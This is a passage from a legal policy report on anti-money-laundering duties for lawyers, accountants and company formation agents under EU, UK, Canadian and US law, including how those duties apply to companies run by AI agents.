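Like FATF's standard, Article 69 applies where there is suspicion or reasonable grounds for suspicion, and it covers attempted transactions and transactions of any size. Gatekeepers must also report suspicions that arise because a client could not or would not complete the checks. A formation agent may therefore have to report a prospective client it turned away over a forged passport.

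This duty is broader than FATF's in two ways. Article 69 does not limit reports from lawyers and accountants to cases in which they engage in a financial transaction for the client. It also covers the intended use of the money. If the importer's company earned its money honestly but meant to spend it on stolen goods, the gatekeeper would have to report that too. This matters for AI-run companies because an AI agent could earn money legally and still use it to commit a crime.

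The gatekeeper bases its suspicion on the facts it has, including the client's characteristics, the pattern of transactions, and whether the activity fits what the client said at the start. It does not need to know which crime is involved. For the furniture company, €3 million in consultancy fees would probably be enough to require a closer look. The gatekeeper must keep a record of that assessment for five years, even if it decides not to report.

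After filing a report, the gatekeeper must hold the transaction. If the financial intelligence unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days, the gatekeeper may go ahead after weighing the risks. For example, a formation agent that reports the importer's company on a Monday and hears nothing could form the company by the end of Thursday, but would still not be allowed to tell her about the report. It could also choose to drop her as a client. If delay is impossible, or would spoil an investigation, the gatekeeper can act first and report immediately afterwards.

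The intelligence unit can also request information from a gatekeeper that has reported nothing. Gatekeepers normally have five working days to answer, and in urgent cases the unit can demand an answer in less than 24 hours. This power could be useful against an AI-run company that no professional found suspicious. If a bank in another country noticed something odd, the unit could ask the formation agent for its file and find out which humans appeared in it.

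Article 72 protects gatekeepers who report in good faith from liability for breaking confidentiality, even if no crime took place. Professionals in the same firm or network are allowed to discuss a report among themselves, and lawyers, accountants and banks involved in the same transaction are often allowed to as well.

### The exemption for legal advice and litigation

Under Article 70, lawyers, notaries, auditors, accountants and tax advisers do not have to report what they learn while assessing a client's legal position. They also do not have to report what they learn while defending or representing a client in judicial proceedings, including advice on how to start or avoid them, whether they learn it before, during or after the proceedings. In both cases, they do not have to hand over the information when the intelligence unit asks for it.

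Formation agents are not on this list. If the importer tells her lawyer about an old tax debt to find out whether she can legally run a company, the lawyer does not have to report it, but if she tells a formation agent while ordering the company, the agent has no exemption.

The exemption ends if the professional takes part in money laundering or in the crime that produced the money, gives the advice for the purpose of such a crime, or knows that the client wants it for that purpose. Suspicion triggers the ordinary duty to report, but merely suspecting the client's purpose does not end the exemption. That bar is deliberately high, although authorities may infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a lawyer who ignored obvious evidence could not simply deny having understood it.

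The harder cases involve a client who wants both advice and help with a transaction from the same lawyer. Suppose the importer asks whether her brother may lend the company money, and then asks the lawyer to draft the loan and receive the funds. The first request concerns her legal position, while the second is help with a transaction, which Article 3 covers. If she mentions while asking for advice that her brother's money is in cash and that he won't say where it came from, the lawyer has to decide which request that information belongs to, and the text contains no test for deciding.

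A member state may withdraw the exemption for particular types of high-risk transaction, as long as it respects fundamental rights. It may also let lawyers and accountants send their reports to a professional body, an arrangement that the European Court of Human Rights has treated as a safeguard for lawyers. The body must pass the reports on promptly and unfiltered.

### AMLA's standards and clients run by AI

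The Regulation leaves much of the detail to AMLA, so AMLA's standards are a natural place to look for rules on clients who act through software. The European Banking Authority wrote the first draft of the due diligence standard, and most of the responses to it came from the financial sector. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) describes how AMLA then reworked the draft so that other professions could apply it too. AMLA's consultation in the spring of 2026 drew 325 responses, and more than 1,600 stakeholders joined the hearing.

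On 1 October 2026 AMLA announced the final draft of the due diligence standard, along with standards on one-off transactions and corporate groups. According to AMLA's summary, the due diligence standard covers the information to collect and verify, lighter checks for lower-risk clients, verification without a face-to-face meeting, electronic identification, and the screening of politicians and their associates. Neither this summary nor the one that opens the draft standard mentions clients who act through AI agents. The omission suggests that the issue was not among AMLA's priorities, though a summary could easily leave out such a detail.

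The Regulation is clearer. Its articles on due diligence, ownership and reporting discussed above do not mention AI. Articles 75 and 76 mention it only as a tool for gatekeepers, who may use AI to assess clients provided that a human has a meaningful part in any decision to accept or refuse one, and the client can ask for an explanation. None of these articles requires the gatekeeper to check whether a human makes the client company's own decisions.

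AMLA could fill this gap without new legislation. It has to review the due diligence standard regularly to take account of technological change, and by July 2027 it must publish guidelines on the signs of suspicious activity. It has already issued guidelines on how firms assess their own risks. Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment* reports that these will require lawyers and fiduciaries to show that their controls actually reduce the risk of laundering. A firm that thought of AI-run clients could include them in its risk assessment now.

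Timing may be a more immediate problem. The Commission still has to adopt the due diligence standard, which AMLA proposes should apply six months after it enters into force. Unless the standard enters into force by about 10 January 2027, the Regulation will start to apply first, and gatekeepers will have to rely on its general wording in the meantime.

### The United Kingdom changes its supervisors

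The UK has left the EU but kept similar duties for professionals, and failing to report a suspicion can be a crime there. The UK is now reforming how it supervises compliance. In a November consultation, HM Treasury (2025) counted 22 private-sector bodies that supervise lawyers, accountants and formation agents, alongside the tax authority, HMRC. The government confirmed in June 2026 that it intends to transfer all of this supervision to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's main financial regulator. In *AML/CTF supervision reform* (2026), Lewis Silkin expects new "fit and proper" tests and fees for the firms. The existing supervisors will remain in place until the FCA takes over, which is due to happen by 2029, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Treasury publishes response to consultation on transferring AML supervision to FCA*. The change still needs an act of Parliament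 and an agreed delivery plan, according to CILEx Regulation's *AML supervision change and FCA consultation*.

Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the professional bodies will keep their wider role in setting standards, but the office that oversees their anti-money-laundering work will no longer be needed. The UK is abandoning an arrangement that the EU's new laws still allow, in which professional bodies supervise their members and a public authority oversees those bodies. A single supervisor could compare law firms with formation agents and notice a client who moves between them. But it would have to learn several professions at once, and the FCA's experience is mainly with financial firms.

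## The professions' case against reporting on clients

Bar associations in Europe and Canada went to court to challenge governments' anti-money-laundering rules for lawyers. They lost the main cases in Europe and won in Canada. The American Bar Association (ABA) instead asks lawyers to vet their clients and turn some away without telling the government. Lawyers mainly object to reporting clients. They object much less to checking clients' identities, which Canada's professional bodies themselves require.

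### What the bars argue

Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, argued at length against reporting on clients when he took France to the European Court of Human Rights, and several European bar bodies supported him. *Case of Michaud v. France* (2012) sets out their arguments.

Their main concern was candour. France's National Bar Council warned that clients would withhold information "for fear of being reported", and that a lawyer who did not know the facts could not advise or defend them properly. Suppose the furniture importer has an old tax debt. If she thinks her lawyer might report her, she may not mention it, and the lawyer has no chance to persuade her to pay. A reporting duty could therefore prevent some advice that would have stopped a crime.

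The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) argued that a lawyer's work cannot be divided neatly into advice and transactions, and that clients who believed everything they told a lawyer was secret might incriminate themselves by accident. Michaud called a lawyer's reporting of a client "self-incrimination by proxy", and added that clients who do not know about a report cannot correct a mistaken suspicion.

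The bars also see reporting as a threat to lawyers' independence. A lawyer is supposed to take the client's side, if necessary against the government. The CCBE argued that a lawyer who secretly reports a client becomes an "agent of the State" with a conflict of interest. The Law Society of Alberta used almost the same phrase about the Canadian government's plans.

Michaud and his supporters doubted that the reporting duty was necessary. French criminal law already punished money laundering severely, and a lawyer who failed to talk a client out of a dubious transaction could face charges for aiding it. Lawyers could take almost no cash, and client money had to pass through a special fund. But criminal law mostly punishes laundering after it has happened, and a lawyer with no duty to ask questions can claim not to have known about it.

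The professions also object to the cost, and small firms have the strongest case. French lawyers who handle transactions must write down their procedures, train their staff and monitor their own compliance. A large firm can hire someone to do this, but a sole practitioner has to find the time. The Australian government likewise estimates that most of the annual cost to the smallest businesses comes from running the compliance programme rather than checking clients. This supports simpler programmes for small firms, but it is a weak argument against reporting, because a firm that rarely suspects anyone will rarely have to file a report.

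### The Belgian bars' case

In July 2004, several bar associations asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul parts of the law that applied the EU's second anti-money-laundering directive to lawyers. They argued that the duties to report clients and to answer the authorities' questions violated professional secrecy and lawyers' independence, and with them the right to a fair trial. The court referred the fair-trial question to the EU's Court of Justice.

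In June 2007 the Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled that lawyers' reporting duties did not violate the right to a fair trial. Its press release on case C-305/05, *Right to a fair trial not infringed by the imposition on lawyers* (2007), summarises the reasoning. The duties applied only when lawyers helped with certain financial or property transactions, or acted for a client in one. This work usually has no link to court proceedings, so the right to a fair trial does not cover it. The directive also exempted litigation. The Court considered the remaining duties justified by the need to fight money laundering, which helps organised crime to grow.

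This reasoning fits company formation well. When the importer asks a lawyer to set up her company, she is not in a dispute with anyone, and she could have asked a formation agent to do the same job.

However, the Court had answered only the question about fair trials. It had not addressed the right to privacy of clients who never go to court, whom confidentiality also protects. Belgium's constitutional court filled part of this gap in January 2008, when it held that privilege covers legal advice even when no proceedings are expected. Privilege still has limits. A lawyer who is doing work covered by the reporting duty and fails to dissuade a client from a laundering transaction must inform the head of the bar, and should stop acting for the client.

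### Michaud v France

Michaud's case raised the privacy question directly. In July 2007 France's National Bar Council, despite its objections to the reporting duty, adopted rules requiring lawyers to set up procedures for complying with it. Lawyers who failed to do so faced penalties up to being struck off. Michaud, who specialised in financial and tax law, asked the country's highest administrative court to annul the rules. The court refused in 2010, and he applied to the European Court of Human Rights.

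The Court rejected the French government's argument that Michaud, who had never had to report a client, was not a victim. He had to either give up his idea of confidentiality or risk his career, and the Court held that this interfered with his rights under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. It also accepted that communications between lawyers and clients deserve more protection than others, because lawyers cannot properly defend clients without promising them confidentiality.

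In December 2012 the Court unanimously held that the interference was lawful because it was proportionate to its aim, mainly for two reasons. First, the duty to report applied only to transactional work, much of which other professions did under the same duty, and exempted litigation and legal advice. Second, French lawyers sent their reports to the head of their bar, who passed on only those that met the legal conditions, so a fellow lawyer decided what was privileged before the government saw anything.

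This reliance on the bar's filter narrows the ruling. The Court approved the duty "as practised in France", so it might have decided differently about a country whose lawyers report straight to the intelligence unit. According to the French government, the only other EU countries that had chosen a similar arrangement were the Czech Republic, Denmark, Portugal and Spain. The EU's 2005 directive already required professional bodies to forward reports "promptly and unfiltered", and the new Regulation repeats that requirement. France kept its filter under the directive, but a regulation leaves less room for national variations. If the filter disappeared, a lawyer could plausibly challenge the duty again.

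Michaud also argued that the system achieved too little to justify the intrusion. France's intelligence unit had received 20,252 reports in 2010 and forwarded only 404 to prosecutors. The regulated professions as a whole had submitted 19,208 of the reports, and lawyers had submitted none, though Michaud attributed all 19,208 to lawyers. The Court drew no conclusion from the figures and pointed to the system's deterrent effect. The lack of reports from lawyers weakens both sides' arguments, because clients had little reason to fear reports that lawyers weren't filing, while France had weakened confidentiality in principle and learned nothing from lawyers that year. The duty may have kept some criminals away from lawyers, but the figures cannot show whether it did.

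### Why Canada came out differently

Canada's Supreme Court ruled on a scheme that did not require lawyers to report on their clients. The government had already exempted lawyers from the reporting provisions, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In 2008 it tried milder rules, under which lawyers who received or paid out money for clients would have to identify them, keep records of the transactions and run a compliance programme. Officials could then inspect those records at the lawyer's office without a warrant. The Federation of Law Societies of Canada, which represents the country's regulators of lawyers, challenged the scheme before it took effect for lawyers.

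In *Federation of Law Societies of Canada v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada found most of the country's anti-money-laundering rules for lawyers unconstitutional. The search powers violated the protection against unreasonable searches because they did far too little to protect privileged documents from officials. The Court accepted that fighting money laundering was an important aim, but held that a law may not interfere with privilege more than is "absolutely necessary".

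The record-keeping rules failed for a different reason. The Court recognised a new constitutional principle that the state may not impose duties on lawyers that undermine their commitment to their clients' causes. Lawyers who disobeyed the rules could go to prison, so their liberty was at stake. In a passage that Mondaq quotes, the Court reasoned that clients would see lawyers who collected this information as "at least in part, acting on behalf of the state". Two of the seven judges dissented in part.

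The Canadian and European courts were judging very different laws, so their rulings don't necessarily show that Canada values confidentiality more than Europe does. France's bar leaders screened each report, whereas Canadian officials could have entered and searched law offices themselves. The French duty applied to listed transactions and exempted litigation. Canada's applied to most payments made through a lawyer, with exceptions for fees, expenses and bail, so a payment to settle a lawsuit would apparently have triggered it. The courts also applied different legal tests. Canada's government had to show that it had impaired lawyers' and clients' rights as little as possible, while the Strasbourg court required only proportionality.

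The legal scholar Alice Woolley, writing on the blog ABlawg (2015), thought the result appeared warranted but found gaps in the reasoning. The majority never analysed whether the record-keeping rules by themselves intruded on privilege, a point on which the lower courts had disagreed. This matters for any future law because, if the search powers were the real problem, a government could require similar records and protect them better. The Court left in place the provisions that let the government write new regulations for lawyers, but *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (Bronskill, September 2026) reported that lawyers were still outside the federal regime.

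### What Canada's law societies require instead

The law societies have their own rules, based on models that the Federation of Law Societies of Canada drafted. A 2004 rule bans lawyers from accepting C$7,500 or more in cash in a single transaction, with limited exceptions, and a 2008 rule requires them to identify clients and verify their identities. The Federation's guidance adds that lawyers may use their trust accounts only for the direct purpose of providing legal services. Lawyers must also withdraw if they know, or ought to know, that continuing would assist a crime, so a lawyer who ignores obvious warning signs can break the rule without knowing what the client is doing.

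The regulators acknowledge the risk. Cumming (2025), in *Anti-Money Laundering, Know your Client Rules, and Other Rule Changes*, a presentation to lawyers in Nova Scotia, called them "gatekeepers" and warned that criminals may use them to create companies and make a transaction look legitimate. The law societies can also demand records, audit firms and discipline lawyers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Legal federation publishes anti-money laundering compliance report*. The resulting system looks much like FATF's standard, except that it does not require lawyers to report suspicious transactions.

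FATF's *Canada's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) called lawyers' exemption "a significant loophole". One reason, according to Damián Torres's *Tracking FATF compliance in North America* (2026), was the part lawyers play in property deals and in forming companies. FATF (2021) raised Canada's rating on due diligence by gatekeepers from non-compliant to partially compliant, and its rating on their other duties, including reporting, to largely compliant. These ratings cover all the professions together, so they do not mean that FATF had accepted lawyers' position. FATF published another evaluation in September 2026, and by late November British Columbia's law society was preparing risk assessment tools in response, according to So's *LSBC readies AML/CTF risk assessment tools for profession* (2026).

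### The American Bar Association's alternative

The ABA writes model rules of professional conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. In August 2023, less than a year after Congress dropped the ENABLERS Act, the ABA amended Model Rule 1.16, on when a lawyer must decline or stop acting for a client. The rule now requires a lawyer to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation" (quoted in Women Criminal Defense Attorneys, *ABA House of Delegates Releases Important Formal Opinion*). If the client persists in seeking to use the lawyer's services to commit or further a crime or fraud, the lawyer must refuse or withdraw.

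The amendment seems to have gone beyond existing law, as a committee draft from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024) concluded, although the ABA says its rules already implied the duty to inquire. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) had required further inquiry when facts the lawyer already knew showed a "high probability" that the client wanted help with a crime. Under that opinion a lawyer could wait for a warning sign, whereas the amended rule requires some inquiry into every client.

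In August 2024, the ABA issued Formal Opinion 513, which explains how far lawyers must go in investigating clients. Some clients call for a substantial investigation and others for much less (Hoeflich, *ABA Formal Opinion 513*, 2024). If a lawyer's first questions leave doubts about a possible crime, the lawyer must make "further reasonable inquiry" but does not have to eliminate every concern (Bloomberg Law, *ABA Says Lawyers Must Assess Would-Be Clients for Crime Risk*, 2024).

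A lawyer may need only a short conversation with an importer who has run a furniture shop for ten years and now wants a company for it. If her brother is contributing cash and neither of them will explain where it came from, the lawyer has to ask more. If the lawyer concludes that the siblings want the company to hide stolen money, the lawyer must turn them away. But the ABA's rule doesn't require a report, so the next lawyer they visit won't know what the first one learned. In the EU, a report could reach a financial intelligence unit that a bank had already told of its suspicions about the brother. The ABA's approach keeps an honest lawyer from helping with a crime and lets the lawyer tell the client openly what the problem is, but it does little to help anyone catch the client.

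The amendment's sponsors also wrote that it would "demonstrate to the U.S. Government" that lawyers took their obligations seriously, according to Wernz's *The lawyer as private investigator* (2023). But adoption has been patchy. Wernz reports that Minnesota had not adopted the change by July 2025, and Blawg401's *Legal Ethics for New Lawyers* notes that the ABA's rules do not govern lawyers in California. Enforcement is also weak if state bars rely on complaints, because a launderer is unlikely to report a lawyer for asking too few questions.

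### What survives for each profession

Lawyers still have a strong objection to reporting on clients when they defend them, conduct litigation or give legal advice, and the EU exempts all three. The objection is much weaker when they form companies. Formation agents do the same work and have to report, so exempting lawyers would give the clients with the most to hide a reason to choose a lawyer. Having bar leaders screen reports can help when a client asks for both legal advice and help with a transaction. The Canadian ruling is a good reason to keep officials from searching lawyers' files without a warrant.

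An AI-run company could benefit from the same protection, because a company can itself be a lawyer's client. If its AI agent asked a lawyer whether a plan was legal, the lawyer might have to keep the question confidential, though it is unclear whether a message that no human wrote or approved counts as coming from the client. The reasons for confidentiality apply less well here. The Strasbourg court based its extra protection partly on an accused person's right not to incriminate themselves, which any human owners or employees have but an AI agent does not.

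Accountants can make a similar argument about candour when they advise on tax law, and the EU gives them the same exemption when they assess a client's legal position. The argument is less persuasive for bookkeeping and audits, where the accountant mostly works from records. The argument from independence may even favour reporting by auditors, who are supposed to be independent of their clients so that outsiders can trust the accounts. Reporting a suspicious client fits that role better than it fits a defence lawyer's. Cost is probably the better objection for a sole practitioner with a few dozen ordinary clients.

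Very little of the professions' objection applies to formation agents. They do not represent clients in court, they have no privilege of their own, and the EU's exemption does not cover them. They can still object to the cost of a compliance programme, but an online agent that forms thousands of companies a year can spread that cost over all of them.

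## The United States: few duties, and the failed ENABLERS Act

If the furniture importer formed her company in the United States, the formation agent would have no federal duty to ask for her passport, trace the foreign holding company to her brother, or find out what her company was for. The state that registered the company would generally not ask who owned it either. Some agents ask anyway, but the first business with a legal duty to identify her would probably be the company's bank.

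### How the Bank Secrecy Act picks its businesses

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the basis of American anti-money-laundering law. Its main duties apply to "financial institutions", which the Act defines with a long list of businesses. The list includes banks, casinos, pawnbrokers, travel agencies and car dealers, but not lawyers, accountants or formation agents.

Once a business is on the list, the Treasury decides which duties it has. The Treasury mostly acts through its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which writes the detailed rules and is the country's financial intelligence unit. Congress put people involved in property closings on the list in the 1980s, but in 2002 the Treasury temporarily exempted them from running compliance programmes. The exemption was still in place nineteen years later, when Malinowski and Salazar (2021) proposed ending it in *ENABLERS Act*, a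 summary of a bill they had introduced in Congress.

The duties in FATF's standards depend mainly on the work a business does, while those in the Bank Secrecy Act depend more on the type of business. A bank that helps a customer set up a company must identify the customer, but a law firm doing the same work does not have to. The Treasury can extend the Act to businesses whose activities resemble those of a listed one, so in theory it could cover some gatekeepers without a new law from Congress. It has not tried this with lawyers, accountants or formation agents.

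Banks are therefore the main check. Since 2018, a US bank that opens an account for a company has had to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, plus one person who manages it. But this information can become outdated because, as FATF found in 2024, according to JD Supra, banks had to update it only when they saw a risk, not at regular intervals. A company that never opens an American account avoids this check, although its American certificate may still impress a bank or supplier abroad.

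### Laws that bind professionals anyway

American professionals must still obey several laws that apply to almost any business. One requires anyone who receives more than $10,000 in cash in the course of business, in one payment or several related ones, to report it to the government within 15 days and name the payer. This includes lawyers, and courts have mostly refused to let them withhold clients' names.

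Sanctions law is stricter. It forbids Americans to do business with people and companies on the government's sanctions lists, or with companies in which listed people together own at least half. The Treasury can fine a firm that did not know who its client was, so many firms check names against the lists, though no general rule requires it. The check covers only the name the client gave, so it finds nothing if that name is false or belongs to an unlisted person who lent it.

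Money laundering is a federal crime for lawyers, as for anyone else. A professional commits it by handling a transaction meant to hide the origin of money they know to be criminal. A separate offence covers knowingly dealing in more than $10,000 of criminal money, whatever the purpose. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but carelessness does not, and neither offence creates a duty to report. Lawyers must also look into each client in states that have adopted the American Bar Association's 2023 amendment.

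None of these laws would hinder an AI-run company that earned its money honestly, had no links to anyone under sanctions and paid by bank transfer.

### The rule on house sales

FinCEN came closest to imposing duties on gatekeepers with a rule on residential property. When a company or trust bought a home without an ordinary mortgage, a professional involved in the sale had to report the buyer's beneficial owners to FinCEN, whether or not the sale looked suspicious. The professional was often a title or settlement company, but the insurer Lawyers Mutual listed attorneys among those who might have to report.

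After a delay, the rule took effect on 1 March 2026. Within weeks, a federal court in Texas struck it down nationwide. The Bank Secrecy Act lets FinCEN demand reports of "suspicious transactions", but the court found that FinCEN had not explained why every home purchase without a mortgage was suspicious, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026). The court also thought that another provision of the Act FinCEN relied on was only about procedures. A different federal court had found support for the rule in that provision, according to Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*.

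The government appealed on 11 May 2026. Nobody has to file reports while the appeal is pending, as Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur* (2026) explains. LTAMS's *The FinCEN Rule in Limbo*, a guide for title companies, estimated that the appeal would take 8 to 12 months, which would put a ruling between January and May 2027.

If the Texas court's reading prevails, FinCEN would struggle to use the Bank Secrecy Act as it stands to make formation agents report the owners of every company they form, because most new companies are no more suspicious than most house sales. The agency would probably need Congress to pass a new law.

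### The Pandora Papers and the 2021 bill

Congress had considered such a law in 2021, after the Pandora Papers leak. That October, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the Washington Post and other media organisations began publishing stories based on the leak, which contained almost 12 million records from firms that set up offshore companies and trusts. According to the records, lawyers, registered agents, trust companies and real estate agents had helped members of the global elite hide wealth in the American havens of Wyoming, South Dakota and Delaware. Much of this work may well have been legal, since these professionals had little duty to ask where the money came from.

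The ENABLERS Act (Establishing New Authorities for Businesses Laundering and Enabling Risks to Security Act) followed within days. LegiScan's *US HB5525* (2021) records its introduction in the House of Representatives on 8 October 2021. Tom Malinowski, a Democrat, and Maria Elvira Salazar, a Republican, led a group of six sponsors, three from each party.

The bill would have added seven kinds of business to the Bank Secrecy Act's list: lawyers, accountants, formation agents, investment advisers, dealers in art and antiques, companies that process payments for others, and some public relations firms. Arnold & Porter's *Congress Seeks to Impose AML Obligations on CPAs* (2022) notes that the bill would have covered lawyers only when they took part in financial or related activity for someone else. It would have covered public relations firms if they worked in a way that gave a client "anonymity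 or deniability".

Accounts of what the bill would have required differ in emphasis. Malinowski and Salazar described light duties that the Treasury would design, and said a basic programme might require little more than asking whether suspicious funds came from a crime. *The ENABLERS Act*, by the consultancy Guidehouse, describes heavier duties. It says the newly covered businesses would have had to report suspicious transactions, run anti-money-laundering programmes, carry out due diligence and verify account holders' identities.

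These accounts are compatible, because the bill contained a default. It would have given the Treasury until December 2023 to write rules for the new businesses. If the Treasury failed, the businesses would still have had to comply by 30 June 2024. This default would have made it much harder for the Treasury to leave gatekeepers exempt for years, as it had real estate professionals, whose temporary exemption had lasted almost two decades.

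### What the House passed

The sponsors then looked for a faster route than an ordinary bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, partly because soldiers' pay depends on it, and members often attach other legislation to it. The last major anti-money-laundering law had passed this way. On 13 July 2022 the House adopted an amendment from Maxine Waters, the Democrat who chaired its financial services committee, that added a version of the ENABLERS Act to the defence bill. It passed the whole bill the next day, according to Greenberg Traurig (2022).

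The new text was narrower, dropping investment advisers, art dealers and public relations firms. Jim Richards, a specialist in American anti-money-laundering law quoted by Thomson Reuters, counted four of the original seven professions remaining. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Closing the Gate* (2022) reproduces much of the amendment, which covered company formation, trust services, payment services, and legal or accounting work that involved financial activity and facilitated any of these. It excluded payments for civil or criminal defence.

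Within those limits, it went into detail about who was covered. The Treasury would have had to include anyone who:

- formed or registered companies, or provided a registered office or an address for them
- acted as a nominee shareholder or found someone else to do so
- acted as a registered agent, director, secretary or trustee, or arranged for someone else to do it

This comes close to FATF's definition of a formation agent. It also named registered agents, who are often the only professionals involved in setting up a small company in the United States.

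The amendment left the choice of duties largely to the Treasury, which had to impose at least one of five on each kind of business. The five included identifying customers, running a full compliance programme, reporting suspicious activity and keeping records. The Treasury could have required formation agents to identify their clients and file reports while asking lawyers only to keep records. Depending on the Treasury's choices, the United States could therefore have passed the ENABLERS Act and still fallen well short of FATF's standard.

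Enforcement would have started with random audits a year after the Treasury decided who was covered. *Closing the Gate* called the audit provision the most puzzling part of the text because the amendment did not name an auditor. FinCEN does not examine the businesses it regulates. Other agencies examine banks, and none of them had experience with law firms.

### Supporters and opponents

In the Senate, the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse and the Republican Roger Wicker proposed their own version on 3 October 2022, also as an amendment to the defence bill. Wicker's office presented it in *Wicker, Whitehouse Move to Clamp Down on Kleptocrats & Criminals* (2022) as protection against corrupt foreign rulers and criminals who exploit American professionals. The FACT Coalition, a group of transparency campaigners, welcomed it in *Bipartisan Bill Cracking Down on American Enablers of Money Laundering*.

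Supporters mostly made a national security argument. Foreign policy experts from both parties, including senior members of Donald Trump's first national security team, wrote that Russian oligarchs, Iranian sanctions evaders and fentanyl traffickers needed help to use the American financial system, and often got it from "unwitting or unscrupulous Americans". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the bill his "full support". Whitehouse argued that it made no sense to regulate banks and require disclosure from shell companies if people could avoid both by going to a lawyer or a hedge fund.

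The American Bar Association opposed the bill. Its president, Deborah Enix-Ross, wrote to Congress in October 2022 that the House amendment would undermine the rule of law and citizens' rights. The exclusion for defence work addressed part of this objection, but the House text had no equivalent of the EU's exemption for legal advice. The Treasury could have supplied one by not requiring lawyers to report, though the bar had no assurance that it would.

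Business groups objected to the bill's breadth. In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, they argued that the wording could cover the owners, board members and senior executives of most businesses and charities. The text partly supports this reading. It would have required the Treasury to include "any person involved in" forming a company, buying or selling a stake in one, managing money or wiring it. Taken alone, these words would cover the furniture importer when she filled in a state's form for her own company. But an earlier clause limited the law to people who provide services such as company formation, so the Treasury could probably have left her out. This part of the objection still seems fair, because a clearer draft would have excluded her explicitly.

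The Chamber also argued in its letter that Congress was adding new duties before the Corporate Transparency Act, passed the year before, was in operation. *Closing the Gate* raised the related problem that FinCEN was short of money and already missing deadlines set by Congress. That is a stronger reason to fund FinCEN than to exempt formation agents from the new duties.

The Senate dropped the ENABLERS Act from the defence bill in December 2022. ICIJ, citing media reports and its interviews with members of Congress and staff, identified Senator Patrick Toomey as responsible. Toomey was the senior Republican on the Senate's banking committee, whose agreement the bill needed. An aide told ICIJ that other members and at least one government agency also had reservations, and that a measure like this should go through the regular legislative process. Malinowski rejected the criticism that the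 bill had lacked hearings and debate, and was confident it would pass eventually. He had lost his seat a month earlier, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023.

No version has become law since, and the campaign has narrowed. In April 2026 a coalition of transparency groups asked Congress for rules on the firms that form and serve companies, in Transparency International U.S.'s *Coalition Letter Urging Congress to Extend AML Safeguards to Corporate Service Providers* (2026). The letter describes how money-laundering networks linked to fentanyl had used American formation services, which did not have to verify who their clients were, to create companies that could open accounts. A bill limited to these firms would avoid most of the dispute over privilege and would cover the professionals whom an AI agent is most likely to deal with first.

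### The Corporate Transparency Act

The disclosure for shell companies that Whitehouse spoke of in 2022 came from the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress had passed on 1 January 2021. The Act puts the duty to disclose on companies themselves. Most small companies had to send FinCEN the name, address, date of birth and identity document number of each beneficial owner. Larger companies, and those in regulated industries, were mostly exempt. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name the "company applicant", the person who filed the registration papers or directed the filing. Police and some other authorities could search the resulting database, but the public could not.

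FinCEN did not check the reports, so a dishonest company could have filed a false one. The reports would still have been useful, because lying in one was a crime and investigators would have had a name to start from, as well as the name of whoever had filed the papers. For an AI-run company, the report might have been the only federal record linking it to a human.

Reporting began on 1 January 2024. Companies challenged the Act in several courts, whose orders stopped and restarted the duty more than once. FinCEN had expected the Act to cover about 32 million companies. By March 2025, American companies had filed around 15 million reports.

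That month the Treasury exempted all of them. Its interim rule limited the duty to foreign companies that register to do business in a US state, and these no longer had to report owners who were US persons (broadly, American citizens and residents). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemptions would be permanent, and the final rule took effect three days later. Under the final rule, companies also no longer report company applicants who are US persons, so an American formation agent who registers a foreign company does not appear in its report.

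Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the rule "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". The reporting requirement did burden millions of owners of ordinary businesses, who had to learn about a new form and could face penalties for mistakes. But each company had to give only a few details, and to update them when they changed. The Treasury could have exempted low-risk businesses or simplified the form. Instead it removed the part of the database that covered shell companies formed in the United States, which were the main problem the Act was meant to address.

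FinCEN also plans to delete what US persons have already reported. It argued that privacy, information security and public trust all favoured deletion, and many people who commented on the interim rule had asked for it, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). FinCEN has asked the National Archives, which controls the disposal of federal records, for permission. Public comment on the request closed on 30 November 2026.

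On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon over the exemptions, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the Act by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that the states want the court to cancel both rules and to stop the deletion while the case continues. Sidley says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting information. If it has, a victory for the states would restore the duty to file, but companies would have to submit the deleted information again.

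The Corporate Transparency Act still stands. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reported. A later Treasury could therefore bring reporting back by replacing the August rule, without a new law. As of December 2026, however, neither the importer's American company nor a company with no human behind it had to report its owners to FinCEN.

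### FATF's evaluation of December 2026

FATF rates a country's laws against each of its 40 Recommendations, as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. It separately rates how effective the country's system is at achieving eleven outcomes, from high to low. A country can therefore score well on its laws and badly on effectiveness, or the reverse.

FATF (2026) evaluated the United States on the measures in place when assessors visited from 9 to 27 March 2026, and published its report on 1 December. Pycraft, a critic of the American exemptions, quotes the report at length. FATF calls the American system "mature and highly capable" and rates it high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes. It praises financial intelligence, law enforcement, the recovery of criminal assets and the supervision of the main financial businesses.

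The United States received the lowest grade on the two remaining outcomes, which are the supervision of businesses outside the financial sector and the transparency of companies and their ownership. Lawyers, accountants, formation agents and real estate agents still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties, so a supervisor has little to enforce. FATF wrote in its summary that longstanding gaps in these two areas "create material deficiencies in the system".

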